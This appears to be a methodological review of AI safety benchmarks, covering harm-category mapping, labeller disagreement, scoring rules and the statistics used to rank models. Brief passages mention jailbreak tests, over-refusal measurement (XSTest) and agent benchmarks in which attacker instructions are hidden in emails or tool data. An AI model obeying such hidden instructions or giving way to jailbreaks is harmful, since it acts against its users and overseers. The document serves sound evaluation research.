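SalamahBench is a set of 8,270 harmful prompts for testing Arabic language models, nearly all drawn from nine existing datasets. Abdelnasser and colleagues mapped those datasets' categories to AILuminate's hazards. They dropped one hazard, specialised advice, because the automated judges could not reliably decide whether a disclaimer made an answer acceptable. They put categories with no counterpart into "Others (harm)" or "Others (non-harm)".

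The size of "Others" depends partly on how the source dataset was organised. Ten of the 14 categories in the multilingual XSafety set went into "Others" because XSafety mixes types of harm with styles of attack. WildGuard's categories for misinformation and for sensitive information about organisations also went into "Others (harm)".

Putting prompts in "Others" keeps them available, but a failure rate for that category is hard to interpret. After the mapping, people checked whether each prompt fitted its category, and prompts that failed were also put in "Others" instead of a better category. "Others" could therefore contain both a misfiled prompt about fraud and one about misinformation. Moving prompts there also affects the scores, because the benchmark's category-balanced average excludes "Others".

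Some of the matches are hard to justify from the definitions. WildGuard has one subcategory covering both defamation and encouraging unethical or unsafe actions, and SalamahBench maps all of it to "defamation". A prompt encouraging somebody to drive without a seat belt would count as defamation unless it failed the later check. The main text of the SalamahBench paper doesn't give the number of prompts that failed.

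The two mapping projects also disagree about RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts that both include.

| RTP-LX label | Language study | SalamahBench |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | Harassment | Hate speech |
| Microaggression | Harassment | Others (non-harm) |

AILuminate has no harassment hazard, which probably explains the first difference. But its hate speech hazard requires a protected attribute, which many insults don't involve, so the match is partial at best.

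The second difference is more serious, because the projects disagree about whether microaggressions are harmful at all. Abdelnasser and colleagues follow the rule of mapping by the original definition and call them non-harmful, because the RTP-LX paper describes them as positive or neutral stereotypes. The language study doesn't explain why it treats them as harmful, but its harassment category includes degrading conduct, and a backhanded compliment can be degrading. Anyone comparing coverage figures from the two projects would have to settle this disagreement first.

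### Relabelling every item

The most thorough alternative is to design a new list of categories from the old ones and then relabel every item. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* for GuardZoo, a test set for guard models. They took 32,460 items from nine datasets, including BeaverTails, WildGuard's data and Aegis, and merged overlapping categories into 19. They then reduced these to 15 by merging categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

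They decided against carrying the old labels over because direct mapping "introduces mismatch and noise". Instead, three language models from different companies labelled each item as safe or unsafe and chose the categories it violated. All three gave exactly the same answer for 20,133 items, and that answer became the label. The other 12,327 (38%) went to human annotators, who saw the category definitions and examples from the original datasets.

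The 38% counts disagreements about categories as well as disagreements about safety, because the models also had to choose the same set of categories to agree. Of the items finally labelled unsafe, 35% have more than one category. Two models could both recognise a threat against an ethnic group and still disagree because only one added "physical harm" to "hate speech". Mo and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of disagreement, so the 38% is not a measure of how many items' safety is in dispute.

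The GuardZoo paper's argument that direct mapping adds noise is plausible, because lists like these have few exact matches. But the paper does not report how often the new labels differ from the old ones, which would show how much. It also gives no agreement rate for the human annotators, although it describes training, a qualifying exam and daily checks. It calls GuardZoo human-annotated, but 62% of the labels come from agreement between the models, which could share the same mistake.

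Guard models can score poorly on a dataset whose categories differ from those they were trained on. Llama Guard 3 8B correctly classified 70% of GuardZoo's test items as safe or unsafe, but its average F1 score for naming the right categories was only 3.9 out of 100. After training on GuardZoo's labels, its accuracy on safe or unsafe rose to 88.2% and its category score to 68.8. The much larger gain in the category score suggests that the model had mostly lacked GuardZoo's categories rather than the ability to recognise harm.

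Relabelling does not remove the need for clear definitions. The paper names the 15 categories but does not give the definitions that the annotators used, so anyone mapping GuardZoo onto another list must rely on the names. Judging by the names, the list has a category for sensitive information about organisations and governments but none for private information about individuals. An annotator might label an item containing a private person's home address as "non-violent unethical behavior" or as safe.

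Relabelling tens of thousands of items is too expensive for most testers. They can instead carry labels over where the match is exact or broader, and relabel only the items in narrower or partial matches. They should also reread a random sample of the carried-over items, because the original annotators may not have followed their own dataset's definitions.

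## Testing whether shared taxonomies give shared meanings

Testers would not need to map labels between datasets if every dataset used the same harm taxonomy and applied it the same way. MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, has made the main attempt at such a standard. Other developers can easily copy its category names, but they may apply the same name to different items.

### From version 0.5 to AILuminate

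Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out 13 hazard categories in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. They spent ten weeks on the list, reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They prioritized harms that are illegal in most countries or pose a heightened risk to society or individuals.

The rules for each tested category include an explanation, a list of subcategories, a list of exclusions and instructions for overlaps with other categories. "Non-violent crimes", for example, covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse offences such as theft and fraud. It excludes breaches of contract, as well as littering and speeding, which usually lead only to a fine. If a non-violent crime has a sexual component, annotators label it a sex-related crime instead.

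Some cases are still hard to classify. "Child abuse (non-sexual)" is listed as a non-violent crime, but a note under a different category classes physical child abuse as a violent crime. Presumably beatings are violent crimes and neglect is not, but an annotator has to read both entries to work that out.

AIwire (2024) reported that version 1.0, now called AILuminate, launched in December 2024. *AILuminate* (2025) sorts the benchmark's hazards into physical, non-physical and contextual ones.

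| | Version 0.5 | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories | 13 | 12 |
| Categories with test prompts | 7 | 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090, built from templates, all public | More than 24,000 per language, about half of them public |
| Elections | Separate category | Part of specialised advice |
| Intended use | Feedback only, not for assessing real systems | Safety grades for real systems |

The change to elections affects what the word covers. Vidgen and colleagues gave election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society. In *AILuminate*, elections are part of "specialized advice", together with finance, health and law. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current rules allow a full answer on any of these topics if it includes a disclaimer. Read literally, the rules would allow a model to give a wrong polling date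 if it added that it might be mistaken. Version 0.5 had no election prompts, so there are no old election scores to confuse with new ones.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 is the clearest case of adoption. It follows the MLCommons taxonomy, according to *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026). SalamahBench also uses most of the AILuminate hazards. Other evidence is weaker. The AI Alliance recommends the benchmark to developers in its online guide, *MLCommons AILuminate*. In *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026), MLCommons invites companies to use its risk labels when they assess vendors, but this does not show that companies have done so.

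### One labeller, six definitions

To test whether two definitions mean the same thing in practice, a researcher can have one labeller apply both to the same items and count the differences:

disagreements per 1,000 = 1,000 × (items flagged only under A + items flagged only under B) / number of items.

The labeller has to stay the same because two labellers can disagree even when they use the same definition.

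Berlin and Swanda, of Cisco AI Defense, ran this test on 392 HarmBench conversations. GPT-5.4 labelled each conversation for non-violent crime, harassment and hate speech, using six definitions of each. In each category, four of the definitions came from OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate and Aegis. Cisco wrote the other two, one a single paragraph and the other a much longer "constitution" with decision rules and worked examples. Four people also labelled the conversations using the constitutions.

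The table gives rates per 1,000 conversations. The second column compares pairs of label sources (the six definitions and the human labels). The last two columns show how often three people or three models reading the same constitution did not all agree.

| Category | Pairs of label sources | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 to 20 | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Harassment | Between the other two | 43.4 | 37.9 |
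| Non-violent crime | 209 to 587 | 301.0 | 84.2 |

For non-violent crime, pairs of sources differed on 82 to 230 of the 392 conversations. The pair that differed most agreed on only 41% of them, less than the 50% expected from coin tosses. For hate speech, pairs differed on one to eight conversations. The difficult harassment cases included defamation of politicians and abuse presented as role play.

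The last column helps show how much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. When three labellers split on a yes-or-no label, two of the three pairs disagree, so the average pair of models disagreed on about 56 conversations per 1,000 for non-violent crime (two-thirds of 84.2), far fewer than 209. Changing the definition seems to have mattered more than changing the model, at least when the models had a long definition to follow. The average pair of people disagreed on about 201, nearly as many as the closest two label sources. These comparisons are rough because the last two columns cover only labels for the user's intent.

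### Disagreements about harm and about filing

If the published range for non-violent crime covers every pair of definitions, Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate differed on at least 209 conversations per 1,000, even though their definitions are nearly identical. Both cover fraud, theft, drug crimes, illegal firearms and hacking. AILuminate's definition also includes psychological abuse and begins by allowing responses that only describe crimes.

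Copyright could explain much of the gap. If nearly all of HarmBench's 100 copyright requests were in the sample, they made up about 255 of every 1,000 conversations. Neither definition mentions copyright, because MLCommons has a separate category for intellectual property. GPT-5.4 received one category at a time, without the rest of the taxonomy, so its input didn't specify whether piracy belonged under non-violent crime. It may have classified piracy differently under the two definitions.

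Cisco's constitution explicitly lists piracy as a non-violent crime, while MLCommons would class a response that helps someone pirate a film as an intellectual property violation. Both could still agree that the response is harmful and include it in their overall unsafe rates. The same applies to HarmBench's chemical and biological requests, many of which MLCommons would probably class under indiscriminate weapons.

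Human annotators often treated categories as alternatives too. Berlin and Swanda found that some marked a conversation as financial harm but left non-violent crime blank. That was an error under the constitution, which requires a separate decision on every category. One label per item would have been correct under version 0.5 of the MLCommons taxonomy, whose makers tried to keep the categories mutually exclusive.

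Some of the disagreement also comes from how Berlin and Swanda matched the taxonomies, and a different mapping could have given different totals. Aegis has no category called non-violent crime, so they combined three of its categories, one of which covers encouraging people to use alcohol or tobacco. Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate have no harassment category, so they assembled definitions from parts of other categories.

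The low disagreement rates for hate speech are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because HarmBench has no hate category and there were probably few hateful conversations to disagree about. If two sources each flagged eight of the 392 conversations but had only four in common, they would disagree on eight, or about 20 per 1,000, but their kappa would be only 0.49.

The definitions of hate also differ in ways that HarmBench may not test. Llama Guard 3's definition covers people with serious diseases, while OpenAI's doesn't mention them. Of the five short definitions, only Cisco's names socioeconomic class. A test set with jokes about HIV patients and people on benefits would probably produce more disagreement.

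Another limit is that the comparison used only one labelling model, GPT-5.4, which labelled each conversation once per definition. A different model might fill the gaps in a short definition differently. Without repeated runs, it is also unclear how many of the differences were due to chance. This uncertainty matters most for Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate, because their wording gives so little reason to expect a large difference.

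### What longer definitions changed

Under the harassment constitution, which is more than 300 lines long, a conversation is harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, such as threats or a sustained campaign. A request for a convincing bomb threat with no identifiable victim doesn't count, although two of the four annotators flagged one. Each constitution also has separate labels for what the user wants and what appears in the conversation, so a user's attempt at harassment is recorded even if the model refuses.

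Cisco's own paragraph is a good test of what a short definition loses, because Berlin and Swanda derived it from the constitution and both express the same intentions. GPT-5.4 still gave substantially different labels for harassment and non-violent crime depending on which of the two it used.

To test whether constitutions also make different models agree, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each category, they sampled 200 conversations that their system flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it classified as harmless, then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. In the best case, GPT-5.4 Mini's disagreement with Claude Opus 4.6 about harassing intent fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, the 57-fold reduction in the paper's headline.

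The gains for non-violent crime were smaller. GPT-5.4's disagreement with Opus about intent fell from 10.1 to 1.6 per 1,000, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 7.2 to 2.8. Smaller models struggled with the long documents. GPT-5.4 Nano often flagged harmful-sounding words without applying the exceptions, for instance by treating fictional characters as real targets.

Part of the improvement may come from flagging less. The harassment constitution limits flags to unambiguous cases, and it excludes fiction without a real target and abuse directed at an AI. In some parts of the data, as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment. If two models flag almost nothing, they will rarely disagree. Berlin and Swanda report no kappa for these comparisons, so readers can't tell this effect apart from models understanding the category better.

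Agreement between models also doesn't show that their labels are right. On HarmBench, models using the first harassment constitution missed 65% of the conversations that people had labelled harassment. Many were requests for defamatory stories about named politicians. After several revisions to the constitution, the models still missed 48%. The human labels also have problems. The paper describes about 100 piracy cases that only one annotator in four flagged, but reports just 91 conversations on which most annotators and most models disagreed about intent. Either the models missed some of the piracy too, or the votes on those 100 cases varied.

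Long definitions can make readers of one document agree with each other, but two companies could each write 300 careful lines and still disagree about what counts as piracy. They would need to use the same document to share meanings. Cisco has not released its constitutions because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour and sample attacks, so other companies can copy the format but not the decisions about what each category covers.

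### Overlap within and between benchmarks

Categories within one taxonomy can also overlap. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, examined this in SORRY-Bench, which gives each prompt one of 44 labels. They turned the texts into numbers, averaged them for each category, and compared the averages, as Fortuna and colleagues had done with older abuse datasets. Identical averages score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

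The three most similar pairs were system intrusion and malware (0.289), promoting political beliefs and extremist content (0.273), and sexual crimes and advice on adult topics (0.269). Dong and colleagues call such pairs nearly indistinguishable and argue that models are forced to choose between them arbitrarily. System intrusion and malware do look hard to separate, since a request for a program that breaks into a bank's computers could fit either label.

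The similarity scores don't support such a strong claim. The highest score between any two of the 44 categories is 0.289, well short of 1. Dong and colleagues contrast it with 0.168, the highest score among single-label items in their own benchmark. But 44 categories form 946 pairs, while their 12 form only 66, and the highest of 946 scores will usually exceed the highest of 66. Similar vocabulary is also weak evidence of confused labels, because annotators can easily tell a question about dating apps from one about sexual assault, even if both mention sex. A better test would be to have two people sort the same prompts and count how often they disagree.

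In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the contents of five benchmarks: AILuminate, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and GretelAI. They converted prompts into numbers and grouped them with K-means. The prompts fell into six moderately distinct groups, which the benchmarks covered unevenly. GretelAI concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm, so overall scores from these two would mostly reflect different harms.

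The prompts also differed in length, with medians between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate and over 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix. A model might refuse a one-line request for someone's address but miss the same request in a page of background, so its scores on two benchmarks could differ even if both defined privacy identically.

The study can't show whether a shared taxonomy gives categories the same meaning across benchmarks. Bennion and colleagues grouped prompts from all five benchmarks together instead of comparing one benchmark's privacy category with another's. GPT-4 then named each group after reading four of its prompts. It had to use a category name from Aegis or the label "Other", and it never chose "Other". The prompts therefore ended up under one set of names without anyone comparing the benchmarks' definitions.

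### Two scores and a verdict

MLCommons has since made its rules more detailed. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the standard for version 1.0 as a set of user types, a taxonomy and guidelines for deciding whether a response is "violating". The Jailbreak Benchmark, released in October 2026, uses version 1.4 of the standard, which requires two scores before any verdict.

*Legitimization* measures whether a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. A response gets 0 if it refuses or condemns the behaviour, 1 if it is neutral, and 2 if it endorses the behaviour or carries out the request as a routine task. *Enablement* measures practical help. A response gets 0 for no help, 1 for background or common knowledge, and 2 for specific help that the user could act on. For nine of the benchmark's eleven hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. For the other two,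 privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counts.

The table applies the rule to the earlier request for a letter that cheats pensioners. The responses and scores are invented.

| Response | Legitimization | Enablement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and explains how to report prize scams | 0 | 0 | Not violating |
| Describes in general terms how such scams work | 1 | 1 | Not violating |
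| Condemns fraud, then writes the letter anyway | 0 | 2 | Violating |
| Calls cheating pensioners harmless fun, writes nothing | 2 | 0 | Violating |
| Writes the letter without comment | 2 | 2 | Violating |

The scoring instructions vary by category, but the cut-offs hardly do. For child sexual exploitation, a fictional setting does not excuse the content. For hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content, the text itself is the harm, so a complete and reusable piece of hateful propaganda can score 2 for enablement even though it contains no instructions. This should help with song lyrics, which were a poor fit for the definition in Zhang's judge prompts.

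Maple and colleagues left out specialised advice because its rule depends on whether the answer includes a disclaimer. Someone who has deliberately broken through a model's safeguards won't care whether the answer tells them to consult a doctor. The omission is reasonable for a jailbreak test, but it means the new benchmark doesn't test the most loosely defined hazard.

Nine reviewers scored 40 responses to test the rules. Their agreement was 0.88 for the verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. Reviewers can disagree about both scores and still reach the same verdict. For example, if one reviewer gives a response 2 for legitimization and 1 for enablement, and another gives it 1 and 2, both call it a violation. A single reviewer then labelled the other 819 responses in the set, so agreement was measured on only a small sample.

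The automated judge did much worse. Compared with the human labels, it passed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it flagged safe responses at that rate across the whole benchmark, the overall violation rate would be at least about 38%, but the reported rates are 11% for plain prompts and 19% for jailbreak prompts. The human-labelled responses may have been unusually hard to judge. Whatever the reason, the published error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's scores.

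Reviewers could also still disagree on some cases. A model might reply "Sure, here is a letter that will fool them" and then stop. The reply helps nobody, so enablement is 0. A reviewer who thinks the model accepted the fraud as routine would give 2 for legitimization and call it a violation. One who thinks an unfulfilled request can't count as carried out might give 1 and pass it. The reply would also pass under Yang and colleagues' definition, which requires a response to be useful for it to be a violation.

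### Fixed or renamed

The argument that shared taxonomies have fixed the problem is strongest for narrow categories. Vidgen and colleagues define child sexual exploitation using a fixed age of 18, list grooming and abuse material among its forms, and exclude factual information and ordinary affection from parents. Two teams using these rules would have little to disagree about, although none of the studies here tested several definitions of this category on the same items.

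The inconsistency in definitions of hate speech has mostly been fixed too. Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate share a core definition of hate speech as demeaning people because of characteristics such as race or religion. AILuminate also allows insults based on profession, political affiliation or criminal history. Google's filter, as described, classes profanity as hate speech, and a company with such a filter would remove a real conflict by adopting the shared definition. Borderline cases are still hard to classify. Cisco's annotators disagreed about a request for an article claiming that the Armenian genocide's death toll was exaggerated, and even the long constitution had no rule for it.

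The opposing view, that taxonomies have only renamed the problem, fits the non-violent crime category. This category combines fraud, drugs, hacking and threats, and its boundary with intellectual property depends on which document the labeller has read. Scores for legitimization and enablement don't help labellers place that boundary, because they measure only how bad a response is. A developer who adopts the category's name and short definition without the rest of the taxonomy is likely to draw the boundary somewhere else.

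Specialised advice is also a category with a shared name but little shared meaning. It covers four unrelated subjects, and whether a response passes depends on a disclaimer. The MLCommons taxonomy has no category named harassment, so users have to assemble one from other categories and may choose different parts.

Intellectual property, privacy, defamation and sexual content fall between these cases. The new rules specify what reviewers should look for in each category, which the names alone could not. But Maple and colleagues do not report the reviewers' agreement by category, so it is unclear how well the rules work for any of the four.

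Version 0.5 already partly addresses the problem for non-violent crime by dividing the category into subcategories such as theft, financial crime and property damage. Two developers who disagree about whether piracy is a non-violent crime could still compare their results on fraud.

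## Comparing and combining scores from several datasets

Developers who agree on what counts as fraud and hate must still decide how much weight to give each in an overall score. Averages are often published without these weights, although the weights can determine which model looks safer.

### One set of results, two safest models

In an invented example, a tester sends two models 80 requests for help with fraud and 20 requests for hateful text.

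| | Fraud failures | Hate failures | All items pooled | Average of the two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18% | 30% |
| Model B | 20 of 80 (25%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 22% | 17.5% |

Model A looks safer if the tester pools the items, and model B looks safer if the tester averages the categories. Pooling weights each category by its share of the items, as in the copyright example, so fraud counts for 80%. The category average gives fraud 50% because the list has two categories. The two models tie when fraud has a weight of about 73%, so model B looks safer to anyone who thinks fraud should count for less than that. The category list also affects the weights. Splitting "hate" into racial and religious hate would raise its weight in a category average from a half to two-thirds without adding any items.

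Weighting categories equally also doesn't guarantee them equal influence on the combined score. If every model fails between 1% and 3% of fraud items but between 5% and 60% of hate items, the average of the two failure rates will rank the models almost entirely by their results on hate items.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same models, one pair of models at a time. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same model ahead, and disagrees if they put different ones ahead. For n models,

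tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2).

Four models form six pairs. If two rankings differ only in the order of the top two models, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs on which the rankings agree is (1 + tau) / 2. Tau doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so swapping two adjacent models that are 0.1 points apart lowers it as much as swapping two that are 50 points apart.

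Kendall's W measures agreement among more than two rankings. For each model, add up its ranks on all m benchmarks to get R, and let M be the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 × (sum over all models of (R − M)²) / (m²(n³ − n)).

If four benchmarks rank three models identically, the models' rank sums are 4, 8 and 12, and W is 1. If two of the four benchmarks reverse the order, every rank sum is 8 and W is 0. W is easy to misread when compared with tau, because unrelated rankings have an average tau of 0 but an average W of 1/m, where m is the number of benchmarks. For four benchmarks, that is 0.25.

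Both statistics need a reasonable number of models. The table shows roughly where 95% of tau values fall when two rankings are unrelated.

| Models | Pairs | Range of tau for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| 7 | 21 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| 10 | 45 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 20 | 190 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

### Nine safety tests in one average

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) gives the clearest example of an average that obscures its component scores. It starts from aiXamine, a leaderboard that Deniz and colleagues had helped to build, which averages nine tests into a safety score. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two use OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API to check a model's output for harmful wording. Deniz and colleagues call averaging scores for different constructs into one number "construct mixing".

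To see whether the leaderboard's ranking would hold on unfamiliar prompts, the researchers had a language model write new harmful requests based on a database of real AI incidents. The final set has 830 of these and 938 reworded or disguised variants. Two people labelled a sample of 200 and agreed on 93.5% of them. The researchers tested 24 models, and a judge model decided whether each response was safe.

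| Leaderboard score | Tau with the ranking on new prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All nine tests | −0.016 | −0.394 to 0.360 |
| Seven refusal tests | 0.670 | 0.478 to 0.841 |
| Two wording tests | −0.121 | Not given (p = 0.455) |

The seven refusal tests ranked about 84% of model pairs in the same order as the new prompts did. Averaging in the two wording tests lowered this to about 49%, no better than guessing. For example, GPT-4o ranked 7th of 24 on the leaderboard but 22nd on the new prompts, while Qwen3.5 27B ranked 21st on the leaderboard and 3rd on the new prompts.

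The two wording tests could offset the seven refusal tests in the average because their scores varied more. The Qwen 3.5 models scored only about 42% on the OpenAI moderation test. A model with 98% on all seven refusal tests and 42% on both wording tests would average 85.6%, the same as Qwen3.5 27B's leaderboard score. Most other models had leaderboard scores above 92%, so two low test scores were enough to put Qwen near the bottom.

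The reason for Qwen's low wording scores is less clear. Deniz and colleagues write that models which refuse a lot score lower because they produce little output for the moderation classifiers to flag. But if a high score means that the classifier found little harmful wording, refusals should raise it. The scores may be low because the classifiers also read the Qwen models' visible reasoning, which caused a similar problem in the paper's privacy test. The two wording tests clearly rank the models differently from the refusal tests, but they may not measure harmful wording very well.

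The new prompts also measure refusal, so refusal tests were always likely to predict the results better. A tau of 0.670 is good evidence that the seven tests belong together, but it doesn't show that harmful wording is unimportant, because the new prompts don't test for it.

The pair counts elsewhere in the paper's appendix imply that the correlations cover 20 models, not 24. The published scores for all 24 give a tau of about −0.10 for the nine-test average, which is still close to zero. Tau rises to about 0.26 without the five Qwen 3.5 models, so the near-zero result depends largely on one family. The paper also contains two sets of safety rates from the same judge. Gemma 3 27B is safe on 85.5% of prompts in the main results but 13.5% in the comparison of judges, and GPT-4o's rates are 68.0% and 42.0%, respectively. At least one set seems to come from a different version of the test.

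### The check on HELM Safety

Deniz and colleagues repeated the comparison with HELM Safety, a separate HELM leaderboard that covers ten of their models. It averages scores from five tests. Three use harmful requests, and the other two are XSTest, which they treat as a measure of wrongful refusal, and BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias.

| Score | Tau with the ranking on new prompts, ten models |
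|---|---|
| HELM Safety, published average | 0.600 |
| HELM Safety without BBQ | 0.511 |
| XSTest alone | −0.511 |
| aiXamine, all nine tests | 0.467 |

The negative tau for XSTest makes sense, since a model that refuses nearly everything does well on harmful requests and badly on harmless ones. Averaging it with the other tests does mix constructs. But the published average, which includes both XSTest and BBQ, still agrees fairly well with the new prompts, and even slightly better than the narrower average does. (With ten models, the difference between 0.600 and 0.511 amounts to two pairs out of 45.)

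The last row fits least well with the paper's claim that construct mixing is a general property of safety leaderboards. The same nine-test average had a tau near zero on the larger panel but reaches 0.467 here. None of the ten models belongs to the Qwen family, which probably explains most of the difference. Whether mixing constructs ruins a ranking therefore depends on the models being compared. The check is also slightly flawed, because the HELM list includes Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the new prompts went to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

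### What to do with "ambiguous"

An average can also combine scores that mean different things within a single test. Many judges give a harmful response 0, a safe one 1 and anything in between 0.5. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, point out that 0.5 means different things in different test suites. In AIR-Bench it marks an ambiguous or partial answer, in HarmBench a response that neither complies nor explicitly refuses, and in Simple Safety Tests (100 short, plainly dangerous requests) a response that might be unsafe.

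The value of an ambiguous verdict can decide a ranking. If S is the share of safe responses, U the share of ambiguous ones and a the value given to each ambiguous response, then

mean score = S + a × U.

Suppose model C's responses are 30% safe, 60% ambiguous and 10% harmful, while model D's are 55% safe, 5% ambiguous and 40% harmful. If a safe response scores 1, an ambiguous one scores a and a harmful one scores 0, then with a = 0.5 model C averages 0.60 and model D 0.575. With a = 0, model D scores higher, at 0.55 to model C's 0.30. The order changes at about a = 0.45, so model C is only slightly ahead at the usual choice of 0.5.

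Shaik and colleagues tested 26 small models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. They then re-ranked the models several times, each time counting ambiguous verdicts as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, or leaving them out. Two judges scored the same responses for 16 of the models. The table gives the share of ambiguous verdicts and the average distance between a model's best and worst rank.

| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
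|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, GPT-4o as judge | 55% | 6% |
| Ambiguous, Llama 3.1 405B as judge | 47% | 3% |
| Rank range, GPT-4o | 7.44 places | 0.75 places |
| Rank range, Llama 3.1 405B | 4.50 places | 1.19 places |

With GPT-4o as judge, changing how ambiguous verdicts were counted moved models by an average of more than seven places in a ranking of 16 on HarmBench, but by less than one on Simple Safety Tests. Rankings also changed a lot on AIR-Bench and on SALAD-Bench, a set of about 21,000 prompts. The SALAD-Bench result is weaker evidence because the judge there returns a probability, and the researchers created the ambiguous class by choosing separate cut-offs for each model.

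The rank range measures only how much the ambiguous verdicts affect the ranks, so stable ranks on Simple Safety Tests don't mean that the verdicts were right. The two judges gave opposite labels, one "harmful" and the other "safe", to 11% of responses on that dataset, compared with 4% on HarmBench.

Many of those ambiguous verdicts may be correct, since a small model that responds to a request for a bomb recipe with gibberish has neither helped nor refused. Shaik and colleagues propose multiplying the mean score by the share of clear verdicts, which would cut model C's score from 0.60 to 0.24. This discourages people from trusting an unclear result, but it also makes an incoherent model look more dangerous than it is. Reporting the safe, ambiguous and harmful shares separately avoids this problem. The problem matters less for larger models, which received far fewer ambiguous verdicts on AIR-Bench.

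### Rankings of AI agents

Two studies of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, show how hard it can be to interpret disagreement between rankings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found a W of 0.10 for the 11 with complete results. Four unrelated rankings would have an average W of 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. Recalculating W from the published scores gives 0.15 to 0.19, depending on the correction for ties, which supports the same conclusion.

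Part of this is because InjecAgent, which hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads, was too easy for its scores to rank the models. Ten of the 11 models never failed, and the other failed once in 50 attempts.

Other reversals are much too large to be noise. On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, Grok 4.20 had an unsafe score of 74% and GPT-5.4 had 4%. On AgentDojo, another test with hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Grok and every time against GPT-5.4. A model can reliably refuse harmful requests and still obey an instruction hidden in an email. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference, which a company needs to know about when choosing an agent.

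In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) nearly reported an apparent trade-off that disappeared with more models. Across seven models, they found a Spearman's rank correlation (which also runs from −1 to 1) of −0.64 between recognising harmless records of agents at work and refusing harmful tasks. Models that refused more harmful tasks also tended to raise more false alarms. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

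When they drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate that strongly about as often. Even the correlation across all 18 models depends on the choice of models, since leaving out one company's models changed it to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the company. A small set of models can therefore suggest an agreement or conflict between two safety measures that disappears with more models.

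### Rankings that held up

Rankings are often stable when the task and scoring stay the same. When Deniz and colleagues generated their new safety prompts three times, the rankings had an average tau of about 0.93. Li and colleagues found similar model rankings across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, such as a bank and a travel agency, with taus between 0.76 and 0.92. Changes to the judge prompt and updates to Perspective mostly reordered models whose scores were close.

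*Safety-Flag* offers the best counter-evidence across different datasets. It ranks five language models by how well they decide whether to flag content from seven benchmarks. The benchmarks label different things, from user prompts to descriptions of immoral acts, but leaving out any one of them did not change the ranking.

Five models form only ten pairs, and the F1 scores of these five were widely spread, from 0.824 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.443 for Llama 3.1 8B. The bottom two were 0.196 apart. In a plain average of seven scores between 0 and 1, one benchmark can contribute at most 0.143 to a gap, so dropping any one benchmark could not have reversed the order of those two models. The test might give a different result with twenty models of similar quality.

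Leaving out one benchmark also keeps six-sevenths of the data. The test shows that no single benchmark determines the ranking, but two benchmarks could still rank the models in opposite orders. Comparing the rankings from each pair of benchmarks would be a stricter test.

A stable ranking may also be the wrong one for a particular user. OLMo 2 7B ranked fourth of the five models in *Safety-Flag*, where half of the items are harmful. It wrongly flags 9.8% of harmless content and misses 54.1% of harmful content, while Gemma, which ranked first, wrongly flags 27.2% and misses 7.5%. On a site where 50 in 1,000 posts are harmful, OLMo would make about 120 mistakes per 1,000 posts and Gemma about 262. The site could still prefer Gemma if it considers missing a harmful post much worse than flagging a harmless one.

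### Why two rankings disagree

Different definitions are only one possible reason for a low tau, and it makes sense to rule out the others first because they are easier to test.

| Cause | What to look for | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Small gaps and few items | Split each dataset in half at random and compare the two rankings |
| Saturated scores | Most models near 0% or 100% | Count the models within the margin of error of the best one |
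| Different definitions | The ranking changes although the responses stay the same | Judge one saved set of responses under both definitions |
| Different risks | Large gaps in opposite directions that survive the other checks | Compare the scores category by category |

If the two halves of one dataset have a tau of only 0.5, a tau of 0.4 with another dataset is weak evidence that the definitions differ, because noise could explain it. If the halves have a tau of 0.9, noise is unlikely to explain the 0.4.

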